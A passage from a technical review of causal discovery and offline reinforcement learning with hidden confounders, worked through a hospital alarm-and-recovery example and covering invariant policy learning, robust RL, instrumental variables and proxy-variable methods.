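Quinzan and colleagues extended the approach to outcomes that depend on the features in nonlinear ways. Their quantity is the average squared change in the prediction when the feature is added:

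χ_j = E[ (E[Y | X_j, X_{−j}] − E[Y | X_{−j}])² ]

Their estimator is doubly robust. Its error depends on the product of the errors of two fitted models, so one accurate model can compensate for a less accurate one.

Both methods allow features to share hidden causes with one another. In the driving example, where human activity links brightness to traffic and only traffic affects the reward, both would correctly leave out brightness.

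Both papers assume that no feature shares a hidden cause with the outcome, and Soleymani and colleagues state this directly. Quinzan and colleagues write the outcome as a function of its recorded causes plus noise, and require the noise to be independent of the features. They prove that this condition is necessary with an example of two models that have the same joint distribution. The condition fails in the ward because the alarm responds to severity, which is part of the noise.

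On the ward's data with no other features, the orthogonal score is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2, and the doubly robust quantity is 0.4² = 0.16. Neither is zero, so with enough data both methods would select the alarm. Both methods estimate a predictive quantity very well, but they need the assumption about the noise to interpret it as causal. CBM moves from prediction to cause in the same way, by assuming that the state is fully observable.

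The experiments could not have exposed the problem. In one test, for example, Quinzan and colleagues used real measurements of 25 microbes found on plant leaves as features. They generated the outcome from ten of these in a way that satisfied their assumptions, so no unrecorded feature of the leaves could affect it.

### Clues in the shape of the data

Another way to find an outcome's direct causes is to restrict how the outcome can depend on them, as *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) does. One possible assumption is that the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise. A set of features could then be the causes if the leftover noise is independent of those features. The method reports the features that all such sets share.

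They too assume that the outcome and its causes share no hidden cause, but the independence check can sometimes reveal a confounded feature. Let U, E and F be independent coin tosses with values −1 and 1, and let X = U + E and R = U + F. The best prediction of R from X is 0.5X. When X = 2, the errors R − 0.5X are −1 or 1. When X = 0, they are −2, 0 or 2, with twice the variance. The errors therefore depend on X, so an additive model with X as the only cause does not fit.

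This clue disappears if U, E and F are normally distributed, because the prediction error is then independent of X and the confounded feature looks exactly like a cause. The clue is also absent in the binary ward, where the alarm predicts recovery with a 10% error rate whether it is silent or sounding. If we allow the outcome to be any function of the feature and independent noise, we can describe every dataset this way, as shown at the start of the section.

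*Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) uses changes in the amount of noise to infer causal links. It compares its method, CHARGE, with three others on simulated graphs with three hidden confounders. RFCI, a faster version of FCI, performed poorly when hidden confounding was substantial. LiNGAM, which relies on non-normal noise and assumes no hidden confounders, found about as many true links as CHARGE but did considerably worse on the other measures, including the rate of false links.

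### Recent evaluations with hidden causes

False positives increase quickly when hidden variables violate a method's assumptions. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) tested this with a method that aims to keep false links to 5% of those it reports, using simulated data in which three variables influenced every series. The share of reported links that were false was 4.7% when all three variables were observed, 8.4% when two were, and 18.0% when only one was. The method's power to detect true links hardly changed, so an analyst without the correct graph would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

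Methods designed for hidden causes do not necessarily do better overall. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten time-series methods under 33 violations of common assumptions, in about 30 million runs. They scored each method by the number of errors in its graph relative to the graph's size, so lower scores are better. For effects with a time lag, SVAR-RFCI, which allows for hidden causes, averaged 0.517. An ordinary vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past of all of them, averaged 0.424. Most of the violations did not involve hidden confounders, so these averages show how fragile the methods are in general rather than how well they detect confounding.

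In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic datasets with known causal graphs. Given a new dataset, the network estimates the probability of each causal link and, separately, the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden cause. On 14 real and partly synthetic datasets, its average F1 score for causal links, which accounts for both missed and false links, was 0.531 out of 1. The best of 18 alternatives scored 0.516.

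An analyst of confounded features would want a separate estimate for hidden causes, but the network is still limited by what a single dataset can show. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the training data act as a prior, meaning a set of assumptions about which causal graphs are common. Given only the ward's alarms and recoveries, the network would receive the same input whether severity caused both or the alarm caused recovery. Its estimate would then depend on how often each kind of model appeared in its training data.

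## What do data from several environments add?

The ward's table of alarms and recoveries fits two models. In one, severity causes both the alarm and recovery. In the other, the alarm causes recovery. Data from a second hospital can distinguish these models if its alarms behave differently but its patients recover in the same way.

Hospital A is the original ward. Hospital B has a more sensitive alarm, which sounds for every severe patient and for 60% of mild ones. Half of hospital B's patients are severe, so the alarm sounds for 80% of patients overall. In the rival model, the alarm also sounds for 80% of hospital B's patients, and they respond to it as patients do in hospital A.

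| Recovery rate | Severity causes both: A | Severity causes both: B | Alarm causes recovery: A | Alarm causes recovery: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm silent | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alarm sounding | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All patients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

If severity causes both the alarm and recovery, the new alarm changes the recovery rate at each alarm reading but not the overall recovery rate. If the alarm causes recovery, the rate at each reading stays the same and the overall rate falls.

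In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this kind of comparison into a general method called invariant causal prediction. An "environment" is a hospital, site or period with its own data. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, the analyst tests whether the distribution of the reward given those features is the same in all environments. The analyst then reports as causes only the features that belong to every set that passes. In the first model, only the empty set passes, so the analyst reports no causes. In the second, only the set containing the alarm passes, so the analyst reports the alarm.

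The method keeps only the features common to all these sets because the set of true causes should be one of them. If it is, every feature the method keeps is a true cause. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, so the method keeps a false cause at most 5% of the time.

This reasoning assumes that the reward mechanism is the same in every environment. Hospital B's rates of 1.0 and 0.375 could also arise if the alarm caused recovery and hospital B's patients responded to it differently. The analyst cannot rule this out from the data, and so needs outside reasons to believe that the mechanism is stable. Those reasons are stronger for the biology of recovery than, for example, for a satisfaction score that each hospital collects with its own questionnaire.

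### A bandit with several environments

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, applied this idea to offline learning with hidden variables. They study contextual bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with a single decision per round, like the ward with one treatment per patient. In environment e, under policy π, their model is:

- U ← s_e(X, U, ε_U)
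- X ← h_e(X, U, ε_X)
- A ← g_π(X, ε_A)
- R ← f(X, U, A, ε_R)

X and U can each stand for several variables, and the ε terms are independent noise. The equations for X and U may differ between environments, but the equation for R must stay the same, so an environment can affect the reward only through the features or the hidden variables. The logging policy sees only recorded features, so there is no action confounding. Saengkyongam and colleagues call confounding between features and reward the "complementary problem" to the one most of the literature studies.

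Under this model, the reward's distribution given X, U and A is the same in every environment, but the log doesn't include U, and the distribution given only X and A can change between environments.

Their main example has two features. The environment and U both act on X¹, as a hospital's choice of sensor and a patient's severity both act on the alarm. The environment also acts on X², which affects the reward directly and has no hidden cause in common with it. In the ward, X² could be age, if hospitals treat patients of different ages and age affects recovery. The equations are:

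- X¹ ← γ_e U + noise
- X² ← α_e + noise
- R ← β₁X² + U + noise if A = 0, and β₂X² − U + noise if A = 1

Action 0 is better when U is high. In a training environment with γ = 1, a high X¹ indicates a high U, so the agent learns to choose action 0 when X¹ is positive. In a new environment with γ = −1, this rule does harm.

If β₁ = β₂, and U and the noise terms are standard normal, then choosing the action by the sign of X¹ changes the expected reward by 0.80γ/√(1 + γ²) compared with ignoring X¹. This is a gain of 0.56 in the training environment and a loss of 0.56 in the new one.

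### Which sets of features are invariant

A set of features S is d-invariant if S d-separates the environment from the reward in the graph where only the features in S point to the action. In this example, three paths could connect the environment e to the reward:

- e → X² → R
- e → X¹ ← U → R
- e → X¹ → A → R

The set {X²} passes. Conditioning on X² blocks the first path. X¹ is a collider on the second path and is not in the set, so that path stays blocked. The third path disappears because there is no arrow from X¹ to the action when the policy uses only X².

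No set that contains X¹ is d-invariant, because conditioning on this collider opens the second path. Adding X² doesn't block that path, since X² is not on it. The empty set is not d-invariant either, because it leaves the first path open. {X²} is therefore the only d-invariant set.

The same reasoning applies to larger graphs. If the environment acts directly on a feature that shares a hidden cause with the reward, no d-invariant set can contain that feature or anything it affects. In the ward, this would exclude the alarm and an hourly count of alarms.

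### Why the test needs a different policy

Comparing the hospitals' logs directly can give the wrong answer if doctors used the alarm to choose treatments. Suppose again that 80% of mild patients and 40% of severe ones recover without treatment, and that a drug raises both rates by 20 percentage points. Doctors in both hospitals give the drug to 80% of patients whose alarm is sounding and 20% of those whose alarm is silent. Then 50% of patients in hospital A receive the drug, compared with 68% in hospital B, because more alarms sound in hospital B.

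| Recovery rate | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, in the log | 0.70 | 0.736 |
| All patients, drug by coin toss | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alarm silent, drug by coin toss | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Alarm sounding, drug by coin toss | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The empty set appears to fail the test in the log, but the hospitals' recovery rates differ only because hospital B's alarm leads to more treatment. Under a policy that ignores the alarm, the empty set passes the test and the alarm fails it.

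Saengkyongam and colleagues make this second comparison with the resampling method of Thams and colleagues, a general way to test a hypothesis about one distribution using data from another. To test a set S, they choose a policy that uses only the features in S and resample each environment's records to resemble data from that policy. They then pool the resampled records, regress the reward on the features in S, and test whether the prediction errors have the same average in every environment.

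They prove that testing one such policy is enough if faithfulness holds. This assumption can fail when effects cancel, as in the earlier example of the ward where treatment must match severity. If a coin toss chooses the treatment, half of the patients recover at every alarm reading, however accurate the alarm is. The test would therefore accept the alarm even if it were right 90% of the time in one hospital and 30% in another.

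Testing each treatment separately avoids this. If every patient with a sounding alarm receives the treatment for severe cases, 90% of them recover in the first hospital and 30% in the second. Saengkyongam and colleagues propose such a test, with a correction for running several tests. They also describe a more demanding alternative, which uses half of the data to find the policy most likely to reveal a difference and then runs the test on the other half.

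### When invariance matters, and what it guarantees

Invariance matters only when the log omits information needed to explain differences in reward between environments. If the recorded features account for all of those differences, the best action for given feature values is the same everywhere, so an analyst can pool all the data and use all the features. In the ward, if the log included severity, the alarm's changing accuracy would do no harm, because a policy that uses severity doesn't need the alarm.

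When the log does omit something, Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment:

V(π) = inf_e E^{π,e}[R]

Their algorithm tests every set of features, learns the best policy for each set that passes, and returns the policy with the highest estimated reward in the logged environments. With ten features, there are 1,024 sets to test. For longer lists, they suggest first discarding features that do not predict the reward, or searching greedily by adding or removing one feature at a time.

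They prove two guarantees for the best invariant policy. In every environment, it does at least as well as any policy that gives everyone the same action. Under two further conditions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies, including those that use non-invariant features:

- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly.
- For every environment, another possible environment has the same distribution of recorded features, but there the features that no invariant set can contain carry no information about the hidden variables.

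Both guarantees also require that a d-invariant set exists, that the features can take the same values in every environment, and that any invariance found in the logged environments holds in new ones.

The second of the two further conditions is strong. In the ward where treatment must match severity, it means some hospital might have an alarm that sounds at random. No policy is guaranteed to earn more than 0.5 there, so ignoring the alarm is the best worst-case choice. But if the analyst knows that every hospital's alarm is right 70% to 90% of the time, following the alarm earns at least 0.7 everywhere. The test would still reject the alarm because its accuracy varies, and the invariant policy would earn 0.5.

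### Simulations and warfarin doses

Saengkyongam and colleagues first simulated a version of their two-feature example with three actions. They trained one policy on X² and another on both features, using 10,000 records from either two or six environments. They measured how far each policy fell short of the best possible policy in new environments. This shortfall stayed within a limit for the policy that used only X², but it had no such limit for the policy that used both features and could be much larger in environments unlike the training ones.

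In a second simulation, the researchers did not give the algorithm the invariant sets. They repeated the test 500 times at each of five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 records. The test accepted {X²} at a high rate at every sample size, and accepted the other three sets less often as the sample grew. For the same total number of records, it was better at rejecting those three sets when the data came from more environments.

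They also tried the method on records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between people. The records came from 21 research groups on four continents and include each patient's best dose, so the researchers could compute the reward for any of three dose levels. They sorted the research groups into four clusters by racial composition, as a stand-in for continent, and used ten demographic, clinical and genetic features. They trained each policy on three clusters and tested it on the fourth.

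The invariant policies did about as well as policies chosen only for their estimated reward and policies that used all ten features. The clusters may not have differed enough for invariance to matter. The search for causes found none at the 5% level. A weaker version of the analysis indicated that at least one of two features, race and a variant of the gene VKORC1, was a cause. This is weak evidence about race, because the researchers built the clusters from racial composition, so including race in a feature set would tend to remove differences between the clusters whether or not race affected the dose.

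A modified version of the study was closer to the alarm problem. The researchers deleted the two genetic features and added one computed from them, with coefficients that varied between clusters. This made the genes a hidden cause of both the new feature and the reward, while the new feature had no effect of its own.

The invariant method obtained more reward than both alternatives in most of the test clusters, and nearly matched a version with the confounded feature removed in advance. The exception was the third cluster, where the method failed to exclude the feature, possibly because the other three clusters differed too little for the invariance test to detect the change. Among feature sets that performed about equally well in training, those with higher p-values in the invariance test tended to perform better in the test cluster.

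### An invariant feature need not be a cause

A confounded feature passes the invariance test if the environment does not affect it. Saengkyongam and colleagues give an example in which the hidden variable U affects both the reward and a third feature, X³, but the environment does not affect X³. The set {X², X³} is still d-invariant.

Suppose every hospital in the log has an alarm that is right 90% of the time, and half of the patients in each are severe. The empty set and the set containing the alarm both pass the invariance test. Since the alarm isn't in both sets, invariant causal prediction does not report it as a cause. But if alarms sounded equally often in every hospital, the method would also fail to report an alarm that did cause recovery, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

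An analyst looking for causes keeps only the features common to all the sets that pass, while one looking for a good policy picks the set whose policy earns the most reward. In the ward where treatment must match severity, a policy limited to the common features would ignore the alarm and earn 0.5, while the best invariant policy would follow it and earn 0.9.

Keeping the alarm means relying on it to stay accurate. If it is right only 30% of the time at the next hospital, the policy will earn 0.3 there, and no test on the earlier hospitals could have revealed this.

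A feature can also pass the test because the sample is small. Suppose the recovery rate of patients with a silent alarm is 0.90 in one hospital and 0.85 in another. An analyst would need nearly 700 such patients from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The 5% level limits how often the test rejects an invariant set, but not how often it accepts a set whose relation to the reward changes.

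### A rejected feature may be a cause, or useful

Suppose now that the alarm does affect recovery, severity affects both, and hospitals use different sensors. The set containing the alarm fails because the alarm is a collider between the hospital and severity. The empty set fails because the hospital affects recovery through the alarm. No set passes, so the algorithm returns no policy.

The same thing happens if the hospitals' alarms are equally accurate but one hospital's patients are sicker. In the original ward, if 80% of patients were severe instead of half, the recovery rate of patients with a silent alarm would fall from 0.9 to 0.69, and the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.2, so neither set of features passes the test. But in the ward where treatment must match severity, following the alarm would earn 0.9 in both hospitals. A failed test therefore shows that the relation between the feature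 and the reward has changed, but not that a policy would do better without the feature.

Such failures limit the method's use for finding causes. seqICP, which looks for invariance over time, missed nearly all the causes in the comparison by Mastakouri and colleagues. Saengkyongam and colleagues leave open how to extend their approach from single decisions to longer sequences, where earlier actions change later features.

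### Hidden causes that link only the features

Ding and colleagues study an easier problem, the state-confounded MDP, in which a hidden variable c_t, drawn at each step, affects the features of the next state but not the reward. In the driving example, human activity links brightness to traffic density. A conditional independence test such as CBM's can in principle separate these two features, because the log contains the one that affects the reward.

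Telling whether traffic or brightness affects the reward requires records of heavy traffic at night or light traffic by day. In the driving task that Ding and colleagues built, the training environment has many vehicles in the daytime and none in the evening. The two features therefore predict the reward equally well, and no amount of data from this environment can show which one matters. If the hidden cause, human activity, lasts for several steps, brightness can also help predict later traffic even when current traffic is known. A method that keeps predictors of the relevant features, as well as the features themselves, could then keep brightness.

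Their approach is to look for a policy that works well under the worst plausible distribution of the hidden variable:

V(π) = inf_{P ∈ U(P^c)} V^{π,P}

P^c is the hidden variable's distribution in training, and U(P^c) is the set of distributions within a chosen distance of it. Standard robust reinforcement learning instead lets the next state's distribution vary in any direction, and the resulting set may not include the change that matters.

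They prove that this difference can be large, using a task in which the agent's first action should match a hidden variable that was always 0 in training. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the first step regardless, and 1 at every later step if its first action matched. Standard robust training always produces a policy that chooses action 0 first, however much uncertainty it allows for. Over ten steps, that policy earns 10 in training but only 1 if the hidden variable switches to 1. A policy that tosses a coin for its first action earns 5.5 on average in both cases.

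The agent cannot observe the hidden variable, so the practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates a change in it by editing recorded states:

1. Choose one feature of a recorded state at random.
2. Replace its value with the value from another recorded state, one that differs as much as possible in this feature and as little as possible in the others.
3. Predict the next state and the reward with a learned model, whose sparse causal graph limits which inputs can affect each output.
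4. Train the policy on a mixture of original and edited records.

Editing the brightness of a daytime record produces heavy traffic at night, which the agent never met in training.

The researchers tested RSC-SAC on eight simulated driving and robot tasks. In each task, a link between features changed or reversed at test time. In four tasks, one of the linked features was irrelevant. The table shows the rewards after the change, divided by SAC's reward before it. SAC is the standard algorithm that RSC-SAC builds on.

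| Task | Linked features | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Time of day and traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Driving | Type and speed of vehicle | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lifting a cube | Colour and position of the cube | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wiping a table | Position of a cube and shape of the dirt | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Across all eight tasks, SAC averaged 0.40 after the change and RSC-SAC averaged 0.91. RSC-SAC lost little performance in the training environments, where it averaged about 0.98. Adding a sparsity penalty to SAC also improved its results when one of the linked features was irrelevant, but not when both mattered. RSC-SAC did well when it edited between 20% and 70% of the records, and worse in both environments when it edited more than 80%.

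These experiments let the agent interact with the simulator during training, so they do not show how well the method works with a fixed log. The method would also fail in the original ward. Its reward model uses only recorded features, so if step 2 changed a sounding alarm to a silent one, step 3 would predict a recovery rate of 0.9. The edited records would then add false evidence that silencing alarms helps patients.

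### BECAUSE, an offline method

Lin and colleagues do work from fixed logs. Their method, BECAUSE, learns a model of how states change and then uses it to plan. The model has the form

T(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M μ(s′)

where φ and μ are learned summaries of the current state and action and of the next state. M is a matrix with many zeros, and its other entries show which parts of φ affect which parts of μ. BECAUSE uses conditional independence tests to decide which entries should be zero. When planning, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of states and actions that are rare in the log.

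The method assumes that the causal graph stays the same between training and deployment, although hidden variables may differ. This invariance concerns which arrows exist in the graph, and the method does not check it across several environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues test for a different kind of invariance.

The researchers evaluated BECAUSE on 18 tasks, which combined three simulators, three qualities of logged data, and test environments that either matched the training environment or differed from it. BECAUSE reached its goal 73.3% of the time in matching environments and 43.0% in changed ones. MOPO, a similar method without a causal graph, averaged 28.1% in the changed environments. When the researchers removed the search for causal structure from BECAUSE, its success rate in changed environments fell to 33.2%. BECAUSE had or tied for the highest average in 14 of the 18 tasks.

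These are good results for a method that has to cope with new environments, but they are weaker evidence about confounded features, because only the cube-lifting task changed a link between two features, colour and position.

| Logged data for the lifting task | BECAUSE, link changed | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 32.3% | 46.8% |
| Expert | 93.7% | 91.7% |

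The largest gains came in a task where the number of doors to unlock changed. With expert data, BECAUSE succeeded 82.1% of the time on that task, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. In every task, the agent was rewarded for reaching a recorded goal state, so no hidden variable could affect the reward directly.

### Recent work on combining sites

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (October 2026) starts from a causal graph that the analyst already has. Extra nodes mark the mechanisms that may differ between the sites with data and the site where the policy will run. If a set of features Z separates these nodes from the outcome after the arrows into the action are removed from the graph, the effect of the action given Z is the same across the sites. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that their d-invariant sets are related to this criterion.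 They test for invariance in the data, whereas an analyst using the graph derives it from knowledge of how the sites differ.

The 2026 paper deals mainly with action confounding. Different sites can supply different information for removing it, and the method combines this information into one estimate for the target site. For single decisions and linear models of a fixed size, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. The aim is to predict what actions will achieve at the target site, which does not require finding out whether a feature such as the alarm affects the reward.

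The paper contrasts its approach with a 2025 method by Carranza and Athey, which minimizes worst-case regret over all mixtures of the logged sites. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy for a given mixture. Suppose treatment must match severity, and the alarm is right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another. Following the alarm is the best policy for every mixture of the two, so minimizing worst-case regret would keep the alarm in the policy, while an invariance test would reject it. This protection does not cover a new hospital where the alarm is right only 30% of the time.

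## Which experiments or extra measurements separate the two cases?

The most direct way to find out whether the alarm affects recovery is to randomise which alarms sound. If a hospital can't do that, it can randomise something else that influences the alarm, measure other signs of severity, or record severity itself.

### Setting the feature at random

If a coin toss decides whether the alarm sounds, severity no longer influences the alarm, so any remaining difference in recovery between patients with silent and sounding alarms is an effect of the alarm. The true difference is 0 in the original ward and 0.8 in the rival ward, where the alarm itself determines recovery, so telling the two wards apart takes few patients. With 50 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1. Ruling out effects larger than 0.1 takes about 200 in each group.

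If doctors use the alarm to choose treatments, the hospital also has to randomise the treatment or hold it fixed. Otherwise the comparison includes the effect of any extra treatment doctors give because the alarm sounded.

Whether an experimenter can change a feature without changing something else depends on what produces it. Software generates an alarm or a displayed price, so a programmer can change either one alone. Nobody can set a patient's age. Blood pressure can be changed, but it is hard to change alone. A drug that lowers it may also act on the heart and kidneys, and an experiment with the drug measures all of these effects together. Blood loss also lowers blood pressure, with very different consequences, so "the effect of blood pressure" has no definite meaning until the analyst names the intervention.

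Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, describe the same difficulty at a video service that wants to know how different kinds of video affect its users. A test that promotes funny videos will probably also change how many serious or short videos people watch. Peysakhovich and Eckles call this a "fat hand" intervention because it affects several causes at once.

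### Randomised actions as instruments

If a hospital can't set the alarm directly, it may be able to randomise something that sometimes changes the alarm. Peysakhovich and Eckles give two conditions for such a variable to be an instrument. Nothing else in the system can influence it, so that it is as good as randomly assigned, and it can affect the outcome only through the feature, here the alarm (the exclusion restriction). The instrument must also change the feature, since otherwise there is nothing to compare.

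Suppose a program sends nurses a reminder to silence alarms at half of the beds, which it picks at random. The reminder raises the share of silent alarms from 0.5 to 0.8. The estimated effect of silencing an alarm is then

effect = (recovery with reminder − recovery without) / (silent share with reminder − silent share without)

| Ward | Recovery without reminder | Recovery with reminder | Estimated effect |
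|---|---|---|---|
| Severity causes both alarm and recovery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 / 0.3 = 0 |
| Alarm causes recovery | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Severity causes both, but the reminder itself helps patients | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2 |

The ratio is correct in the first two wards. In both wards, a naive comparison of silent and sounding alarms at the beds without a reminder gives 0.8. In the third ward, the reminder brings a nurse to the bedside, and the nurse sometimes notices another problem and fixes it. This raises recovery by 0.06, so the ratio gives an incorrect effect of 0.2 for the alarm.

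A weak instrument makes this error larger. If the reminder raised the share of silent alarms by only 0.1, the same direct benefit of 0.06 would produce an estimate of 0.6. A weak instrument also makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 patients in each group, the ratio in the first ward has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 if the hospital had set the alarms directly.

The exclusion restriction is the main obstacle to using an agent's own actions as instruments. Most actions are in the log because somebody expected them to affect the reward, and they often do so through several features. A penalty for the action itself also counts as a direct effect. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for silencing an alarm, and the reminder leads nurses to silence alarms for 30% of patients. The average reward then falls by 0.03. Dividing −0.03 by 0.3 gives an estimated effect of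 −0.1, which is the penalty for silencing and not an effect of the silence. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using recovery as the outcome instead of the full reward.

If the alarm affects some patients more than others, the ratio gives the average effect among patients whose alarm the reminder silenced, provided the reminder never causes an alarm to sound. In the ward, 90% of these patients are severely ill, so the ratio would barely reflect an effect limited to mild cases.

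### Several features at once

A reminder that leads nurses to silence alarms might also lead them to dim the lights. One experiment can't separate the two effects, but two different experiments can. Let b₁ be the effect of a silent alarm and b₂ the effect of dimmed lights. Suppose the first reminder raises the share of silent alarms by 0.3 and the share of dimmed lights by 0.2, while recovery rises by 0.02. A second reminder, with different wording, changes the shares by 0.1 and 0.4, and recovery rises by 0.04. Then

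0.3 b₁ + 0.2 b₂ = 0.02

0.1 b₁ + 0.4 b₂ = 0.04

The only solution is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.1, so the lights matter and the alarm does not. If we had used only the first experiment and ignored the lights, we would have estimated the alarm's effect as 0.07.

The two experiments must move the features in different proportions. If the second reminder had changed the shares by 0.15 and 0.1, its equation would be the first equation divided by two and would add no information. In general, an analyst needs at least as many instruments as features. For linear models, the exact condition is that the matrix of covariances between instruments and features has rank equal to the number of features (Schur, Pfister and colleagues, 2026, *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*).

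Fewer instruments than features can be enough if most features have no effect on reward. *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables* (Pfister and Peters, 2022) gives conditions under which the number of instruments can be as small as the number of true causes. If these conditions fail, it may still be possible to identify some of the causes. This is useful for a log with dozens of columns, although the analyst has to assume in advance that few of them affect reward.

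Schur and colleagues also treat whole environments as instruments, and the two hospitals from the previous section can be used this way. Alarms are silent for 50% of hospital A's patients and 20% of hospital B's, and half of the patients recover in both. The change in recovery divided by the change in silent alarms is therefore 0 / (−0.3) = 0. In the rival model, recovery falls from 0.5 in hospital A to 0.26 in hospital B, and the ratio is −0.24 / −0.3 = 0.8. But a hospital is a less reliable instrument than a coin toss, because if hospital B has sicker patients or better doctors, it affects recovery by other routes and the ratio is wrong.

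Since these calculations use only averages, the feature and the reward can be measured in different patients. For example, one hospital department could report alarms and another recoveries. With only a few records from each environment, the standard estimate is biased however many environments there are. Schur and colleagues correct this bias by splitting the feature records within each environment into parts with independent errors.

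### Evidence from thousands of A/B tests

Internet companies face the problem of confounded features on a large scale. They want to improve long-term outcomes, such as whether subscribers stay, but most of their experiments are too short to measure these, so they look for proxy metrics that respond sooner. People with more free time may use a service more this week and also still be using it in six months, even if using it more this week does nothing to keep them.

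Peysakhovich and Eckles suggest using a company's old A/B tests as instruments. These tests compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users. The analyst averages the short-term metric and the outcome within each test group, then regresses the outcome averages on the metric averages. But if most tests have small effects, this procedure reproduces some of the original confounding. In a small group, users may by chance have more free time than average, which raises both of the group's averages.

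Suppose the metric is U + E and the outcome is U + F, where U, E and F are independent with variance 1, so the metric has no effect on the outcome. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.5. Now suppose that each test shifts the metric by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 users per group, the slope across groups converges to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.33

as the number of tests grows. With 10,000 users per group, it converges to about 0.01. Larger groups remove the bias, and more groups of the same size do not.

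Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce this bias by discarding groups whose shift in the metric could easily be chance. To choose the cut-off, they split each group in two and check how well the metric in one half predicts the outcome in the other. The halves received the same treatment, but their members' hidden traits are independent. In simulations based on 798 test groups at Facebook, where they set the causal effects, this method did better than the standard estimator and a Bayesian alternative.

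Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) studied one short-term and one long-term metric across 96 treatment-control comparisons at Netflix in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. When they reduced each experiment from 15 million users to one million, the slope between the estimated effects became about 50% steeper. Even one million users, which would be an enormous sample in a hospital, was few enough to exaggerate the relationship.

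Bibaut and colleagues' correction subtracts the part of the covariance that comes from chance differences between users. This part is (4/n)Ω, where Ω is the covariance of the metrics across users and n is the number of users in an experiment, split equally between two arms. The correction reduced the median bias by about 63%. They measured bias against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so this result shows that the correction works on smaller samples, but not that the full-sample estimate is causal.

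With many experiments, we can also relax the exclusion restriction. An experiment may affect the long-term outcome directly, as long as the direct effects are unrelated, across experiments, to the effects on the short-term metric. The slope then still gives the metric's own effect, but it no longer predicts the full effect of a new product change because it leaves out any direct effect.

That condition can fail too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the terms that rank posts by quality for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active on most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active. If the removal were used as an instrument for short-term activity, the results would imply that such activity drives people away. It is more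 likely that low-quality posts raised activity at first and also put people off directly.

Participants at the workshop broadly agreed that companies should learn proxy metrics from experiments where they can, because correlations across users are confounded. In a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. But many companies have too few long experiments to learn proxy metrics from them. Building an index from ten metrics requires at least ten long experiments, and teams tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments that remain are not typical.

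A biased metric can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that their observational metrics led to much the same launch decisions as the true long-term outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues also describe how such a metric can fail. People who are active on day 7 may tend to be active on day 60, but if a team raises day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, the old correlation no longer predicts the long-term result. In the same way, a silent alarm stops predicting recovery once the agent silences it.

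### Two proxies for the hidden variable

Additional signs of severity can sometimes separate the two cases without an experiment. Suppose the ward's log also contains a triage nurse's rating Z and a blood test W. Each is 0 for mild and 1 for severe, and each matches the true severity with probability 0.8. Given severity, their errors are independent of each other and of the alarm's errors.

Adding the rating and the test result to the state as ordinary features removes only part of the confounding. If the analyst compares patients who have the same rating and test result, then averages over all patients, the apparent effect of the alarm only shrinks from 0.8 to 0.50, because patients who match on both still differ in severity.

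Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, show how two proxies can remove the confounding completely. They write about the effect of a treatment, but the mathematics is the same for a feature x. It requires that:

- given severity, the blood test W is independent of the alarm and the rating
- given severity and the alarm, the rating Z is independent of recovery
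- for each alarm reading x, the matrix of probabilities P(W | Z, x) is invertible.

W can be a negative control outcome, meaning a variable that shares the hidden cause but that the feature does not affect. Z can be a negative control exposure, which shares the hidden cause but does not affect the reward. The method, known as proximal identification, looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

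E[R | z, x] = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w | z, x)

for every z and x. It then averages this function over the blood tests of all patients:

E[R | do(x)] = Σ_w h(w, x) P(w)

Every quantity except h is in the log. For the ward they are:

| Alarm | Nurse's rating | Share with W = 1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Mild | 0.216 | 0.973 |
| Silent | Severe | 0.385 | 0.692 |
| Sounding | Mild | 0.615 | 0.308 |
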